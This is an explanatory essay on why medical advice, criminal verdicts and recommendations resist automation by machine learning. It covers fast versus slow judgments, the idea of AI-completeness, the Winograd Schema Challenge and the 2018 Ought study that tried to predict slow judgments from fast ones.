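# Why medical advice, criminal verdicts and personal recommendations are hard to automate with machine learning

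## What a deliberative task is and why people want to automate it

A deliberative task is one that people do well only by reasoning at length, gathering information or talking it over with others. Examples include giving medical advice after an examination, reaching a verdict in a criminal trial and deciding whether a book is worth someone's time. Machine learning, in which software learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, has automated many things that people do quickly and without effort, such as recognising objects in a photograph or turning speech into text. It has been less reliable on deliberative tasks. Demand for automating them is still high because doctors, courts and reviewers have too little time for their work, and many people already take their questions to a machine.

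### Fast and slow judgments

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) call a judgment fast if most people can give it easily in about 30 seconds or less. A slow judgment is the answer the same person gives after thinking, research, experiment or discussion. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page from Ought, the research organisation that worked with them, illustrates the difference with Mitt Romney's 2012 claim that as governor of Massachusetts he had cut the state's government, not merely slowed its growth. Anyone can guess at once whether that is true, but most people would have to look something up to be confident.

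The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized a similar pair of terms: System 1 for quick, automatic thinking and System 2 for effortful, analytical thinking. His terms describe the mental process, whereas Evans and colleagues classify a judgment by how long it took and whether the person used outside information. By their definition, someone who splits a restaurant bill in ten seconds has made a fast judgment, even though the reasoning was analytical, and a patient who reads about an operation for a week and then follows a gut feeling has made a slow one. This definition is more practical because researchers can time an answer and log a web search but cannot observe which system produced the answer.

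The steps between the first impression and the final answer differ from field to field. A doctor may think of a likely diagnosis within half a minute of meeting a patient with stomach pain. Before advising, the doctor asks when the pain began and what makes it worse, presses on the abdomen, reads the patient's notes, perhaps orders a blood test or a scan, and sometimes calls a specialist. Each finding affects what the doctor looks for next.

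A juror may form a view of the defendant during the opening speeches. The juror then hears the witnesses testify and be cross-examined, listens to the judge's directions on what the prosecution has to prove, and discusses the case with other jurors, who may have noticed or remembered different things. Jurors mostly weigh conflicting accounts and, unlike doctors, do not collect evidence themselves.

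A reader choosing a book starts from the cover, the title and perhaps a star rating. A careful reader samples a few pages, looks for reviews, finds out what the author knows about the subject and asks a friend with similar interests. Even then, the most important judgment comes after finishing the book. Evans and colleagues point out that someone reviewing a non-fiction book for a blog considers whether it gets the facts right and whether they personally learned anything from it.

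*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments*, a set of slides by Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), gives several reasons why such judgments take so long. People reason serially, so each step has to wait for the result of the last. They also spend time deciding what to think about next, running experiments and consulting experts. More time does not always change the answer. A student can tell in seconds that a recorded lecture is inaudible or off topic, and further research won't change that judgment. But a lecture that looks useful at first may contain errors that the student would find only by tracking down its sources. Because fast judgments sometimes match slow ones, the 2018 project tried to predict slow judgments from fast ones.

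### The one-second rule

In 2016 most commercial machine learning was used for fast tasks. Andrew Ng, who then led AI work at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave business readers a rule of thumb in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now* (2016). He wrote that AI could probably automate, immediately or soon, any mental task that takes most people less than a second. His examples included spotting suspicious behaviour on security video, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian and finding abusive posts online. Ng explained that almost all recent progress came from software that takes an input A and quickly produces a simple response B.

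Ng's rule made no prediction about diagnoses or verdicts, and Evans and colleagues note that he meant it as a heuristic, not a scientific conclusion. They were more pessimistic about the longer tasks. They wrote that algorithms that did reasonably well on most instances could still make large errors on the demanding ones, including cases that people would find tricky and cases designed to fool the software. Their slides relate this to Moravec's paradox, the old observation that computers do well at tasks people find hard and badly at tasks people find easy. Computers could search and prove theorems long before they could recognise a cup. Newer methods had brought progress on some of the things that people find easy, but little on medical advice, hiring, verdicts, conference reviews or science.

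The rule no longer marks the limit of what can be automated. Large language models, which developers train to continue large amounts of text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks, now write computer programs that would take a person hours. The time a task takes a person therefore cannot fully explain why it is hard to automate, and there must be a more specific reason for the difficulty that remains with medical advice or verdicts.

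### Where the demand comes from

Health care has the clearest shortage. The World Health Organization projects that the world will lack 11.1 million health workers by 2030, and nearly one doctor in four is already over 55, according to Anews' *Nearly 1 in 4 doctors worldwide approaching retirement age* (2026). The workforce grew from 44.8 workers per 10,000 people in 2006 to 67.9 in 2025, but Europe still has 13 times as many doctors per person as Africa. The size of the shortage also depends on the standard used. ICT&health's *Global health workforce still 34 million workers short* (2026) reports a study that estimated how many doctors, nurses, midwives, dentists and pharmacists are needed for a moderate level of universal health coverage, and found that the world is already more than 34 million short.

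Staff shortages are only part of the problem. Surveys in Africa found that health workers diagnosed 62% of cases correctly and that 40% of patients received treatment in line with standard guidelines, according to Ghana News Agency's *Africa’s Health Workforce growing, but shortages, migration and unemployment threaten gains* (2026). Treatment accuracy fell to 27% in cases with several conditions at once. These results are an argument for advisory software even where a clinician is present. The same review estimated that more than a quarter of the continent's qualified health workers have no job. Better software would not fix that part of the shortage, which comes from a lack of posts.

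Many patients already consult a chatbot. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT health questions. Of its more than 800 million regular users, one in four asks about health care in a given week. These are a company's figures for its own product, but independent polling in the United States also found widespread use. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (March 2026) found that 32% of adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Most of them wanted quick advice, and some, particularly younger adults, had trouble affording or reaching a doctor.

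In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, 28% said they use chatbots to get health information quickly, 25% to work out what is causing a symptom and 22% because the information is free (TecnoAndroid, *Chatbot AI e salute*). *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all of those who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. This is good evidence of demand but much weaker evidence of quality, because a person can find an explanation helpful without being able to tell whether it is correct.

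In the courts, the pressure comes from delays. The Crown Court tries the more serious criminal cases in England and Wales, usually before a judge and jury. It had 80,829 open cases on 30 June 2026, up from 38,341 at the end of 2019, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026). In 2025 it received about 6,200 more cases than it completed. A quarter of that year's trials were "ineffective", meaning they did not go ahead on the day and the court had to reschedule them. Software that weighed evidence instantly would not help when a trial cannot start because a witness or barrister is missing.

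A backlog of criminal cases does not by itself make people want machine verdicts. The British government proposed having judges try some of these cases without a jury, but dropped the plan in October 2026. Alex Norris, the Justice Secretary, said it would have been complicated to implement and also cited the "strength of feeling" about it, according to Nation.Cymru's *Court backlogs will still fall despite jury trials U-turn, Alex Norris says*. Replacing jurors with software would presumably meet more resistance than replacing them with judges. In 2018, Evans and colleagues listed the areas of greatest demand as hiring, the detection of fake or malicious content, medical diagnosis and recommendation. They included verdicts among their examples of slow judgments, but not on that list.

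The number of research papers has similarly outgrown the supply of reviewers. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, when it had 21,921 technical reviewers, or about one per paper (NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025). If each paper is to get three or four reviews, each reviewer has to read three or four papers carefully. *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (ACL Rolling Review, 2026) reports that a review system for research on language and computers receives more properly prepared papers in some cycles than it can handle, and that its parent association is considering limits on submissions for the first time in its history.

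Readers and viewers face the same surplus but have no reviewers to help them. Evans and colleagues give the example of a student who needs video lectures for a thesis on recent Chinese history. If finding the errors in one lecture takes five hours of fact-checking, the student cannot vet even a short list and will take whatever a recommendation system puts at the top.

### What a model can learn from

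Whether machine learning can meet this demand depends on how developers can signal to a model that an answer was good. The three main options are labelled examples, people's ratings of the model's answers, and automated checks.

Ng described supervised learning, which is learning from labelled examples. The developer collects many inputs and labels each with the answer the model should learn to produce. The training program measures how far the model's output is from the label, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the next output closer. The method's weakness, according to Ng, is that it needs a lot of labelled data. A photo tagger needs tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, and a speech recogniser needs tens of thousands of hours of recordings with transcripts. Language models don't need separately added labels in their initial training, because the label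 at each point in the text is the next word.

A label can differ from the ground truth, which is the answer people treat as correct when they score a judgment. For a picture of a cat, the two almost always match. For a patient, the label may be what the doctor wrote down during the visit, while the ground truth may be what a scan showed a month later.

When developers train a language model on ratings, people score its answers or pick the better of two. The developers usually train a separate model to predict these ratings, then adjust the language model until its answers earn high predicted scores. The method is attractive for open-ended questions because nobody has to write an ideal answer, but it depends on raters being able to recognise a good one.

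Training a model takes hardly any human time when a program can check the results. The model attempts a math problem or coding task many times. A program compares each answer with the known solution, or runs the code against tests, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely.

Labelled examples of a deliberative task can be collected, but they are slow and expensive to produce. Ought points out that a single judgment can take five hours of work. Evans and colleagues offer a rough guess of two hours of expert time, or $100, per label. At that rate, 100,000 labels, an ordinary number for training a photo tagger, would cost $10 million. At five hours each, they would occupy 250 people for a year. Developers can get labels for much less money from the decisions that courts and conferences already make. But Evans and colleagues observe that these records don't show how much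 effort went into each decision. A reviewer's score looks the same whether the reviewer spent ten minutes on the paper or two hours. The record of a verdict also doesn't show whether the jury was right.

Ratings are easy to collect for almost any task, including deliberative ones, but most of them are fast judgments. A patient who rates a chatbot's advice straight after reading it does not yet know whether the advice was sound. The rating is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what is wanted. Clicks and likes are also proxies when used for recommendation. Evans and colleagues argue that a system trained on them optimizes a subtly wrong objective, because the student would prefer the lectures that another student had carefully checked. They add that YouTube's published method also uses watch time, but they think this still depends mostly on fast judgments. A developer could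 pay experts to do the research before they rate, but the ratings would then cost as much as slow labels.

Programs mostly cannot check the answers to deliberative tasks. No program can establish whether a jury should have convicted, or whether a particular book will be worth a week of a particular reader's time. Software can check some parts of these tasks, such as whether a dose is within the permitted range, whether a court decision cited in an argument exists, or whether a model picked the listed answer to an exam question. Training on answers that programs can check has contributed much to the recent gains in mathematics and programming, so those gains are an uncertain guide to how well models will advise a patient.

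### Four possible sources of difficulty

A machine could do badly on a deliberative task for several reasons, and fixing one problem may not fix the others. The reasoning may be too hard, which is why some people call such tasks AI-complete, meaning that doing them well would take general, human-level intelligence. The machine may lack information, such as a swelling that a doctor would feel but the patient would not think to mention in a typed message. Developers may have too few human judgments to train on, because each takes hours of skilled work, or the judgments may be poor because people made them in haste. There may also be no agreed right answer to learn, since two careful readers can disagree about a book, or two juries about the same evidence, without either having made a mistake.

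## The claim that these tasks are AI-complete

Calling a task AI-complete implies that a machine able to do it well could do any other intellectual task too. The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term in the 1980s by analogy with the "NP-complete" problems of complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. Evans and colleagues used it in their 2018 report on slow judgments. If medical advice or verdicts are AI-complete, the obstacle to automating them is the reasoning they require, and more labels or a better-designed chatbot would not remove it.

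### What completeness means

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every yes answer has a solution that a computer can check in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². Finding the solution may take much longer. For the hardest problems in NP, the usual methods take exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps. Šekrst (2020), in *AI-Completeness*, gives the example of a program that runs for 2ⁿ hours, which is about 43 days when n is 10 and about 120 years when n is 20.

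Computer scientists compare problems by reduction, which means translating one problem into another. For example, a university may want to fit its exams into five time slots so that no student has two at once. To translate this into a colouring problem, the university can draw a dot for each exam and join two dots if any student takes both. A timetable exists exactly when someone can colour the dots with five colours so that no two joined dots match. Colouring is at least as hard as timetabling, because the translation takes little work and a fast method for colouring dots would therefore also be a fast method for timetabling exams.

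A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. Graph colouring, the general version of the dot puzzle, is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Mathematicians can prove this because NP has an exact definition, which lets them reason about all its problems at once.

The AI version began without such a definition. Erik Mueller used the term in his 1987 doctoral thesis on daydreaming by computers, where he wrote that solving any one AI problem would solve all the others. The *AI-complete* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, defines such a problem as one whose solution presupposes human-level intelligence, and adds that it is "just too hard". Its two examples are seeing and using language as well as a person does. *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, by Yampolskiy,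 quotes the entry's 1991 version, which differs from the 2003 version only in the year by which all attempts had failed.

Yampolskiy also quotes Stuart Shapiro's arguments from a 1992 encyclopedia. Shapiro reasoned that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would also be a complete intelligent system. He argued similarly for vision, problem solving and knowledge representation. These arguments give reasons to expect the tasks to be connected, but they don't include a procedure for turning a vision problem into a language problem. The term "AI-complete" is still mostly a way of saying that something is very difficult, as LessWrong's *AI-complete* entry points out.

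### Attempts at an exact definition

Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, tried to make the idea measurable by adding a person to the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine can pass a question to the person and use the answer to continue. They measure the work needed to solve a problem with two numbers, one for the person and one for the machine.

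Šekrst gives some of their results. Recognising printed text probably takes a fixed amount of human work however long the document is, while the machine's work grows polynomially with its length. In the Turing test, a judge converses by typing and tries to tell whether they are talking to a person or a machine. A conversation of n sentences takes work proportional to n from both the person and the machine, provided the person remembers what came before. If the machine has to resend the whole conversation at every turn, it transmits 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 sentences, so its work grows as n². The person's work also grows as n² if reading time is counted.

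These pairs show how much of a task still depends on a human, which makes it easier to compare progress across fields. But the model does not describe what the person does to answer a question, so recognising a smudged letter and spotting a lie can each count as one call for human help.

Yampolskiy's definition, published in 2012, is closer to the original analogy. He imagines a "human oracle" that can do whatever any human mind can do. A problem is AI-complete if the oracle can solve it and every other problem the oracle can solve converts into it in polynomial time. Yampolskiy argues that the Turing test qualifies because the judge may ask anything, so the judge can type in any problem that some person can solve and read the solution from the reply. He then reduces the Turing test to answering questions, and answering questions to understanding speech, since text-to-speech software can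 read a written question aloud.

The claim's weak point is its standard for passing the Turing test. A machine passes by replying as a person would, and most people asked to prove a difficult theorem would say they can't. A machine that gave the same reply would pass without solving the problem. Yampolskiy's proof works only if the judge expects the answer of the most capable person alive. He also offers an oracle that averages everyone's answers, but then the result covers only what an average person can do. Either way, the class of AI-complete problems consists of whatever human minds can do, and nobody has described exactly what that is. Šekrst concluded in 2020 that these problems still had no complete mathematical formalization.

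In *AI-completeness*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, the AI pioneer John McCarthy (2007) called the notion worthwhile even though nobody had proved anything to be AI-complete. His candidate was deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic is valid, meaning true whatever its terms refer to. This formal language can express most of mathematics and many other problems, so a machine that could always decide validity could solve a great deal. But logicians have proved that no program can do this for every sentence. Shipman (2007), in *AI-completeness*, replied that the problem looked AI-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in the class. It would be AI-complete only if people could compute things that machines cannot, because otherwise people could not solve it either and it would fall outside the class.

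### Why a trial could require general intelligence

The argument that verdicts are AI-complete works like a reduction. For any factual question that people could settle by investigating it, one can invent a trial that depends on the answer. If a builder is tried for manslaughter after a balcony falls, the prosecution may blame the cheap bolts the builder chose and the defence a flaw in the steel that nobody could have seen, so the verdict depends on an argument about metal fatigue. If the charge is forging a will, the court may have to consider handwriting, the age of the ink and whether a witness was really abroad on the day of signing. A bankrupt who moved savings into a brother's account may be guilty only if the purpose was to hide them from creditors, which is a question about motive. A system that reached the correct verdict in every possible trial would have to be able to judge anything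 that two sides can dispute.

Yampolskiy excludes chess from this argument because a board position can encode very little information. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so a position carries at most about 237 bits, roughly as much as 30 characters of plain text. Trial evidence has no such limit, and neither does the subject of a non-fiction book, so the argument applies both to reaching a verdict and to judging whether a book gets its facts right. Interpreting the law can also require broad knowledge. According to a research profile of the University of Illinois' Eyal Amir, people easily interpret the intentions of laws and lawmakers, but AI research has struggled to find a general solution to problems of this kind.

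However, the argument assumes a system that is right in every possible trial, which no jury could be. Jurors depend on expert witnesses to explain metal fatigue and sometimes believe the wrong one. In Yampolskiy's terms, perfect verdicts would be AI-hard but not AI-complete, since no human can deliver them. A machine that only had to match a jury could get the balcony case wrong and still meet that standard.

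Most real cases are also much narrower than these. A shoplifting trial may depend on whether the defendant is the person in a video, and a drink-driving trial on whether the breath-testing device worked. The proof that a problem is NP-complete likewise concerns its hardest instances. Šekrst mentions the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of points. Its yes-or-no version is NP-complete, yet people find routes almost as short as the shortest known.

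In 2003, Luis von Ahn and colleagues defined an AI problem, in a definition Yampolskiy quotes, as a set of cases, a probability for each case, and a function that gives the right answers. A program solves the problem to level δ if it answers a randomly drawn case correctly, within a set time, with probability at least δ. For verdicts, the probabilities would reflect how often each kind of case reaches court, and δ would be the accuracy of a good jury. A program could then succeed without general intelligence by handling video identifications and breath tests well, even if it failed every case about metal fatigue.

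The rare cases still matter because they can be hard to recognise. A burglary with clear video evidence looks routine until someone notices that the camera's clock was an hour slow and the defendant was at work when the burglary actually happened. Noticing this requires some knowledge of clocks, cameras and work shifts, and other unusual cases will require different knowledge. The AI-completeness argument is therefore more persuasive for a system that decides every case alone than for one that passes unusual cases to people, but the second system still has to recognise which cases are unusual.

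### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Whether to rely on the label "AI-complete" depends partly on how well experts have identified tasks that need general intelligence. The Winograd Schema Challenge is a useful test case because its designers chose a task they thought would need it and published their reasons. Hector Levesque proposed the challenge in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test, in which evasive chatter can fool a judge. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, set it out in full in 2012.

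A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In the best-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big. "It" refers to the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it refer to the suitcase. The schemas are named after Terry Winograd, who in 1972 used a similar pair in which councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or because "they" advocated violence.

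The test uses one randomly chosen sentence from each pair. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun will be right for one version and wrong for the other, so on average it scores 50%, no better than guessing. The designers also tried to exclude sentences that a program could answer just by knowing which words often occur together. For instance, they rejected a pair about a racing car passing a school bus because "racing car" and "fast" often appear together in text.

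Levesque and colleagues concluded that a system would have to work out what was going on in the sentence to do better than guessing. They expected this to take common-sense knowledge of space, time, emotions and social life, probably written out in a formal language, although they did not rule out statistical methods. They considered claiming that anything that passed was very probably thinking in the full human sense, but preferred the weaker claim that it would be behaving in a way that, in people, shows thinking. The task is a fast judgment by Evans and colleagues' definition, because its designers wanted readers to answer without even noticing the ambiguity.

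At first the test seemed as hard as they had hoped. In the only contest, held in 2016, six systems attempted 60 pronoun problems taken from existing texts. The best scored 58%, and the organisers awarded no prize, according to New York University's *The Winograd Schema Challenge* web page. But *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes rapid progress in 2019. In May a system reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1%, compared with around 95% for people.

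Progress on these pronoun puzzles came from language models. They first learned which words tend to follow which, and some researchers then trained them further on many similar puzzles. Nobody had to write down facts about containers or councillors. A model can choose between the trophy and the suitcase by putting each in place of the pronoun and comparing how probable the resulting sentences are.

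Some of this success came from faults in the test. Kocijan and colleagues report that 37 of the 273 sentences, or 13.6%, were solvable from simple word associations. In one, a tree falls through a roof and "it" needs repairing. Roofs are repaired far more often than trees, so a program can work out what "it" refers to without modelling the accident. Other researchers found that scores dropped significantly when they tightened the scoring, corrected for such clues, and accounted for puzzles that had leaked into the training text.

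Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had predicted this outcome in an email to Davis in February 2011. He expected clever engineers to find tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped design the test, agreed that he had been right. In their paper, they admitted the mistake of assuming that because people use common sense to resolve the pronouns, a machine would have to do so too.

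Later evidence also suggests that high scores overstated what the early models could do. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) reworded each puzzle in a larger set of the same style so that the missing word came at the end. Every model they tested did worse, with the largest Llama 2 model falling from 78% to 70%. The rewording also changed how the researchers scored the answers, which may explain part of the drop. The result supports Hofstadter's view of the systems that first beat the test, but all the models tested were much weaker than those of late 2026, so it is not evidence that current models lack common sense.

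Vision and language understanding were also on the early lists of AI-complete problems, yet software now recognises objects, translates between languages and answers questions about photographs. If the label applies only to the hardest cases, it doesn't tell a developer whether a useful product is possible. Vision, for example, could still be called AI-complete on the grounds that seeing as well as a human means coping with every possible scene, and machines have mastered only part of that problem.

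### What long reasoning in 2026 shows

Results from 2026 make it hard to defend the label by arguing that pronouns and photographs call only for fast judgments, and that the real barrier was extended reasoning, in which one mistake can spoil hours of work. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that on November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

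AI has improved as much at programming. In 2012 Yampolskiy classed programming as AI-hard and wrote that no program could do it outside strictly restricted domains. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A five-hour fact-check should not be too long for a model that can keep an argument or a large program consistent through tasks of that length.

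One reading of this history is that the label "AI-complete" was wrong. Experts repeatedly named a task that seemed to need general intelligence, and then a system without it did the task in another way. On this view, calling verdicts AI-complete describes how people reach them and is weak evidence of what a machine would need. Progress could come from a narrow method, or could stall for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

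The other reading is that the label "AI-complete" was roughly right and general ability is now arriving. The language models that beat the Winograd challenge were early members of the family of models that now translate, describe pictures, write software and prove theorems. On this reading, Mueller's claim that solving one task would lead to solutions for the others looks more plausible than it did in 2019, even though the first solutions were partial. Models would then become able to give advice and reach verdicts as they improve.

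If the second reading is right, skill in mathematics and programming should carry over to tasks where no program can check the answer. So far it has carried over unevenly. In a November 2026 test by Sarah Wang, new models did no better than chance at choosing between research proposals. Greater intelligence also would not supply a decisive fact that is missing from the evidence in a trial. Mathematical proofs don't have this problem, because a proof contains everything needed to check it.

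Comparing the machine with a competent doctor can help separate these explanations. The doctor receives exactly what the machine received, such as a patient's typed message, and cannot examine the patient or ask questions. If the doctor gives good advice and the machine does not, the machine's reasoning or knowledge is probably at fault. If the doctor does just as badly, human-level intelligence was not enough, and the system needs more information before a better model can help.

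## The 2018 attempt to predict slow judgments from fast ones

Even if a machine can do the reasoning a deliberative task requires, its developer still has to pay for the human judgments it learns from. In 2018 Evans and colleagues tried to reduce that cost by training models on many cheap, fast judgments and only a few slow ones. They collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people, but concluded that their dataset was a poor test of the idea. One of their two tasks was checking political statements, which people now ask chatbots to do every day.

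### The cost of slow labels

An unnamed presenter's slides about the study give a rough guess of $100 for a two-hour expert label. At that rate, a million labels would cost $100 million and take about a thousand people a year of full-time work. A 30-second judgment at the same hourly rate costs about 42 cents, so one slow label costs as much as 240 fast ones. With $1 million, a developer could buy 10,000 slow labels, or 5,000 slow labels and 1.2 million fast ones.

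Evans and colleagues thought a mixture of fast and slow judgments could be better value if the fast ones sometimes match the slow ones and people also state how confident they are. In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a set of slides about an earlier pilot study, Evans illustrates this with an imaginary participant called Alice. After 20 seconds, she gives a 0% probability to the claim that Obama will enforce Sharia law, and long research doesn't change her answer. She first gives 50% to the claim that Marco Rubio skipped 18 defence votes, then 100% after research. A model that learned to tell such cases apart could rely on her quick answer about Sharia law and treat her 50% about Rubio as a sign that she had not yet made up her mind.

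Other people's answers may help too. If Bob usually reaches the same conclusions as Alice, his slow answer is a clue to hers. Clicks and likes are easy to collect, but Evans warned that a system trained only on such signals might do well at first and would eventually diverge from what people conclude after careful thought. The slow labels were meant to prevent this.

### Two tasks with a timer

Existing collections of film reviews, paper scores and court verdicts contain final judgments but no quick guesses by the same people. The researchers therefore built a website, ThinkAgain, that asked each participant to answer the same question three times.

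In one task, participants made Fermi comparisons, judging whether one quantity was smaller than another. These are named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was famous for his back-of-the-envelope estimates. In one question, participants judged whether the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between the hands of a clock at 1:45, was below 15 million. Moscow has more than 12 million people, so anyone who notices that the angle is larger than two degrees can answer no without calculating the product. Participants had to answer without looking anything up.

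The other task used statements that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated. Participants judged whether each statement was true, and they could search the web. One statement was a claim by the politician Rob Portman about how many jobs Ohio had lost since the government passed its stimulus package.

Participants had 15 seconds to enter the probability that a Fermi comparison was true, then another 60 seconds to change their answer, and then another 180. For PolitiFact statements the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds, so even a slow judgment took no more than eight minutes. Participants could also stop early, so some "slow" judgments took less than 30 seconds.

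On the Fermi task, 619 people gave 18,577 judgments about 2,379 questions. On the PolitiFact task, 594 people gave 7,974 judgments about 1,769 statements. Only a third of the judgments were slow, or about 2,700 for PolitiFact. In both tasks the median participant answered five questions.

Most participants were volunteers who came through social media and wanted to get better at judging probabilities. The pilot had used paid online workers, but the researchers struggled to find a payment scheme that rewarded effort without tempting people to look up the Fermi answers.

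Ought gave the volunteers feedback on their calibration, which is how closely their stated confidence matched how often they were right. About 90% of the statements that a well-calibrated person calls 90% likely are true. The researchers wanted the models to be calibrated too. They did not expect accurate predictions for every question, but a system with reliable confidence levels can pass uncertain cases to a person.

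### What the models had to predict

Each model had to predict one person's slow answer to one question. Evans and colleagues write a person's answer as h(q, u, t), where q is the question, u is the person (or "user") and t is 0 for the fast answer, 1 for the medium one and 2 for the slow one. The model's prediction is ĥ(q, u, 2). They scored the predictions by mean squared error:

MSE = (1/|T|) × Σ [h(q, u, 2) − ĥ(q, u, 2)]²

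T is the set of question-and-person pairs kept back for testing, |T| is the number of those pairs, and Σ adds up the results for all of them.

Suppose a model predicts that Alice will give a statement a probability of 30%, and she ends up giving it 10%. The difference is 0.2, and its square is 0.04. If the model also predicts 30% for Bob and he answers 80%, the squared error is 0.25. The mean squared error for the two predictions is 0.145. Lower is better, and squaring makes one large miss count more than several small ones. A model that always predicts 50% is never off by more than 0.5, so its squared error never exceeds 0.25.

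The participants instead aimed to minimise the squared difference between their answer and the truth. This rule rewards people for stating their real confidence. Someone who is rightly 90% sure can expect an error of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 by answering 90%. Answering 100% raises the expected error to 0.1.

Evans gave two reasons for predicting Alice's opinion of the truth rather than the truth itself. First, the project eventually aimed to predict judgments that depend partly on preferences and have no objectively correct answer. Second, the "true" labels from PolitiFact are also expert judgments, some of which are wrong.

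To imitate a tight budget, the researchers hid many of the slow answers during training. In the most severe version, the models saw slow answers for only about 3% of the question-and-person pairs. For each slow answer in the test set, the researchers removed the same person's medium answer to that question, and removed the fast answer with 80% probability. The models usually had to predict a person's slow answer without seeing the fast one, so the scores mostly reflect how much a model can learn from that person's answers to other questions and from other people's answers to the same question.

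### Collaborative filtering and Bayesian regression

Several of the models used collaborative filtering, the method that film and music services use to predict someone's rating from the ratings of people with similar tastes. The service starts with a mostly empty table that has a row for each person and a column for each film. A "nearest neighbours" program fills an empty cell in Alice's row by finding people whose ratings resemble hers and averaging their ratings of the film.

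Matrix factorization, labeled SVD in the study, describes each person and each film by a few numbers. The program adjusts these numbers until multiplying a person's numbers by a film's gives roughly the known ratings, then uses the same multiplication to predict the missing ratings. The 2018 study used questions instead of films and probabilities instead of ratings. If the average answer is 0.5, Alice's number is 0.2 and the question's number is 1.5, the program adds their product, 0.3, to the average and predicts 0.8. The researchers entered each person's fast, medium and slow answers as if they came from three different people, because the standard software could not represent time. They also tried neural networks that kept the order of the answers.

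The Bayesian regression did not take into account who gave each answer. For each question, it pooled everyone's answers and fitted a straight line to how they changed with more time. If the average moved from 50% for fast answers to 40% for medium ones, the line would predict 30% for slow ones. A line based on three or four answers can easily be wrong, so a hierarchical model of this kind also learns the typical pattern across all questions and relies on it most when a question has few answers.

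### The results

The table gives the mean squared error of the main methods, first with all the slow answers in the training data and then with only about 3% of them.

| Method | PolitiFact, all | PolitiFact, 3% | Fermi, all | Fermi, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.127 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.134 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
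| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Bayesian regression | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
| Truth, with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Truth, with average response | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

The Bayesian regression scored best on both tasks. It reduced the error by about 10% on PolitiFact, from 0.137 to 0.123, and by 29% on Fermi questions, even though it used neither the person's identity nor the wording of the question. The other models gained little or nothing from modelling individual people.

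When the researchers hid nearly all the slow answers, the best methods kept roughly two-thirds of their advantage over guessing 50%. This gives some support for buying mostly fast judgments, although the advantage was small to begin with. In the pilot, Evans had compared ways to spend the same amount on human work, and models did better with a mixture of quick and slower judgments than with mostly the quickest ones.

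The last two rows of the table are for models that had access to the correct answers. One predicted that everybody would give the right answer with full confidence, and it did far worse than guessing 50% because people were often unsure or wrong. If a statement is true and Alice says 60%, a prediction of 100% has a squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.01 for a prediction of 50%. If she mistakenly says 20%, the errors are 0.64 and 0.09.

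The other model predicted the average response to true statements or to false ones. The published scores give a rough estimate of that average. If h is the probability a person gave that a true statement was true, the error from predicting certainty is (h − 1)², which equals (h − 0.5)² − (h − 0.5) + 0.25. The first term, (h − 0.5)², is the error from predicting 50%. For a false statement, the same equation holds with 1 − h in place of h. On PolitiFact, the two errors averaged 0.242 and 0.137, so 0.242 = 0.137 − m + 0.25, where m is how far the average answer lay on the correct side of 50%. This makes m 0.145, which means people gave the correct side a probability of about 65% on average. Predicting an answer near that level produced an error of 0.112, much lower than the 0.242 from predicting certainty.

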